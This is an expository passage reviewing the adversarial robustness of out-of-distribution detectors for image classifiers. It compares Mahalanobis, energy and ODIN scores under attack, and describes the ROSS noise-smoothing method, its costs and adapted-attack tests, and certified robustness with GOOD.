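Mahalanobis distance detected PGD attacks on the ResNet-50, presumably because features that overshoot are also far from the class averages. OpenMax might detect them for the same reason. But Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing against DeepFool, and it is vulnerable to attacks designed to fool it. Karunanayake and colleagues describe a study by Fort and colleagues in which even a one-step attack on the Mahalanobis score lowered its AUROC by about 57%.

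An attack by Kaya and colleagues makes altered images statistically similar to natural ones in every layer of the network. An energy detector had an FPR95 of 95% against this attack, the same as guessing.

### What counts as robust

Lorenz and colleagues start from a definition that allows only changes that preserve an image's meaning, so an altered ID image remains ID. They add that an adversarial image must have a different attention map from the original, meaning that different parts of the image most influenced the classifier's decision.

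This condition describes what an attack does to the classifier but doesn't specify what a robust detector should do. It also sets no minimum difference, so almost any harmless change could satisfy it. DeepFool left the maps very similar for many images in the paper's own measurements.

Their four-level plan for testing detectors is more practical:

1. Use strong attacks, which rules out FGSM.
2. Test on larger datasets and networks, such as ImageNet classifiers.
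3. Design a way to counter the attacks.
4. Test against attacks adapted to the detector, including OOD images altered to look ID.

Lorenz and colleagues want every new detector to pass through at least the first level, but they don't consider resistance to adapted attacks the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That position is reasonable for a system that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that attackers have reason to study.

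### Attacks aimed at the detector

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that attacking only the classifier is a weak test of a detector. They altered ID images, OOD images or both to change the detection score itself. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, almost all earlier methods did worse than guessing, including ones designed to resist attacks. Some of those defences had been tested only against changes of 1/255 or attacks on the classifier.

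*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests the energy score and ODIN under such attacks. Each cell shows AUROC in percent, first with ID images altered to lower their scores, then with OOD images altered to raise theirs.

| Training set and largest change | MSP | Energy score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.44 / 57.81 | 72.34 / 55.20 | 69.08 / 52.57 |
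| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 48.73 / 25.06 | 51.22 / 22.85 | 50.43 / 25.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.89 / 3.76 | 20.79 / 3.24 | 24.81 / 5.62 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 32.40 / 21.83 | 20.47 / 22.73 | 27.76 / 31.36 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 18.46 / 5.73 | 2.11 / 5.23 | 4.75 / 10.90 |

When CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset, changing out-of-distribution images by two brightness levels reduced the energy score and ODIN to close to chance at detecting them. As predicted, it was easier to make out-of-distribution images look in-distribution than to make CIFAR-10 images look out-of-distribution. With CIFAR-100, the energy score was slightly more vulnerable to in-distribution images altered to look out-of-distribution.

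Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN should partly resist attacks that raise scores, because it already raises every score. ODIN did better than the energy score against such attacks on CIFAR-100, but the difference on CIFAR-10 was small.

### ROSS: smoothing with random noise

An attack is tuned to one exact image, so adding random noise can disrupt it. Stoica and colleagues use this idea in ROSS, which works on top of an existing score and needs no retraining. ROSS has four steps:

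1. Make 25 copies of the image, each with different random noise.
2. Compute the base score of every copy, and take the median, M.
3. Compute the median distance of the 25 scores from M. This measures instability, σ.
4. Add a bonus for stability if M is above a threshold S95, which 95% of held-out ID images exceed.

The final score is

min(S95, M) + max(0, M − S95) × (1 + λ/σ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus and is usually 0.05. The median helps because an attack has to shift about half of the copies to move it far. The bonus relies on the idea that noise changes the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images. The threshold prevents the bonus from helping outsiders whose scores are stable but low.

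With the energy score as its base, ROSS raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 from 51.2% to 71.5% for altered ID images and from 22.9% to 70.0% for altered OOD images. At 8/255, it reached 57.0% and 51.2% respectively, much better than the energy score alone but still close to guessing. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it reached only about 44% for both kinds of image.

The stability bonus may contribute little to this. It never moves an image across S95, so at that threshold ROSS makes the same decisions as the median alone. On unaltered CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images, the FPR95 of the two differed by less than half a point, as expected. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.8% for ROSS and 53.8% for the median alone, perhaps because S95 was below the cut-off used in the test. The main attack results don't include the median alone, so they don't show how much the bonus helps under attack.

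### What smoothing costs

More noise protects better up to a point, but it also makes ordinary images harder to judge. The table shows AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10, with ROSS applied to GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The attack columns again give results for altered ID images first and altered OOD images second.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Unaltered images | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
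|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 65.98 / 55.65 | 44.82 / 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 71.11 / 66.65 | 54.90 / 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 71.95 / 71.62 | 56.85 / 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.41 / 57.21 | 55.80 / 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. On unaltered images, this lowered AUROC by more than six points compared with the lowest noise level and raised FPR95 from 32.2% to 45.8%, a loss they call minimal. With energy as the base, ROSS averaged an AUROC of 84.4% on unaltered images, while the plain energy score averaged about 90% over the same six OOD datasets in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

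ROSS also needs 25 forward passes per image. On a graphics processor that handled the copies together, the time per CIFAR image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. The increase could be much larger with larger images or weaker hardware.

### Whether the attacks were adapted to the defence

The main tests of ROSS used attacks on the base score, not on ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack that accounts for the random noise, but it was weaker, leaving the detector's AUROC about three points higher. They argue that this is normal at low noise levels, because the gradient of the base score is more precise than an average over noisy copies.

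The adapted attack failed, which is some evidence that the protection is real, but the test covered only CIFAR-10 at 4/255, with five noisy copies instead of 25. A better-designed attack might succeed.

*TriScore* combines a version of the energy score with two other signals: how easily a small change in the features would alter the prediction, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. On four ImageNet networks, it had a higher average AUROC under attack than any of 15 other post-hoc detectors. None of those attacks was adapted to the detector, so the results don't show how well it would withstand attacks that were.

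### Measured and certified robustness

Attack tests measure robustness only against the attacks that researchers try, so a detector's worst-case performance may be lower than the tests show. Karunanayake and colleagues list an AUROC of 88.9% at a perturbation size of 8/255 for ATOM, a detector trained on altered outliers, but *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports tests in which ATOM was not robust.

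Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a given size can alter a decision. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced GOOD, a method that computes a guaranteed upper limit on the classifier's confidence after any allowed change to an OOD image. If the limit is below the cut-off, no such change can make the detector accept the image.

GOOD finds this limit by tracking the range of possible values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a can lie between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.19 and 0.21. Its output must lie between 0.35 and 0.45. Repeating this for every unit gives a range for the final output. In an ordinary network, the ranges usually become too wide to be useful after several layers, so GOOD trains the network to keep them narrow.

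The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC, and the AUROC measured under attack is an upper bound. For GOOD, Karunanayake and colleagues list 67.8% and 68.6%, so the worst case must lie between them. These values are for pixel changes of up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255, much smaller than the usual 8/255. The proofs also cover only altered OOD images, so they give no guarantee against false novelty.

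GOOD's proofs require special training, so they don't apply to the energy score, ODIN or OpenMax on an ordinary classifier. Smoothing might provide a certificate without retraining. Stoica and colleagues cite earlier work that used medians to certify object detectors, but they don't provide a certificate for ROSS.
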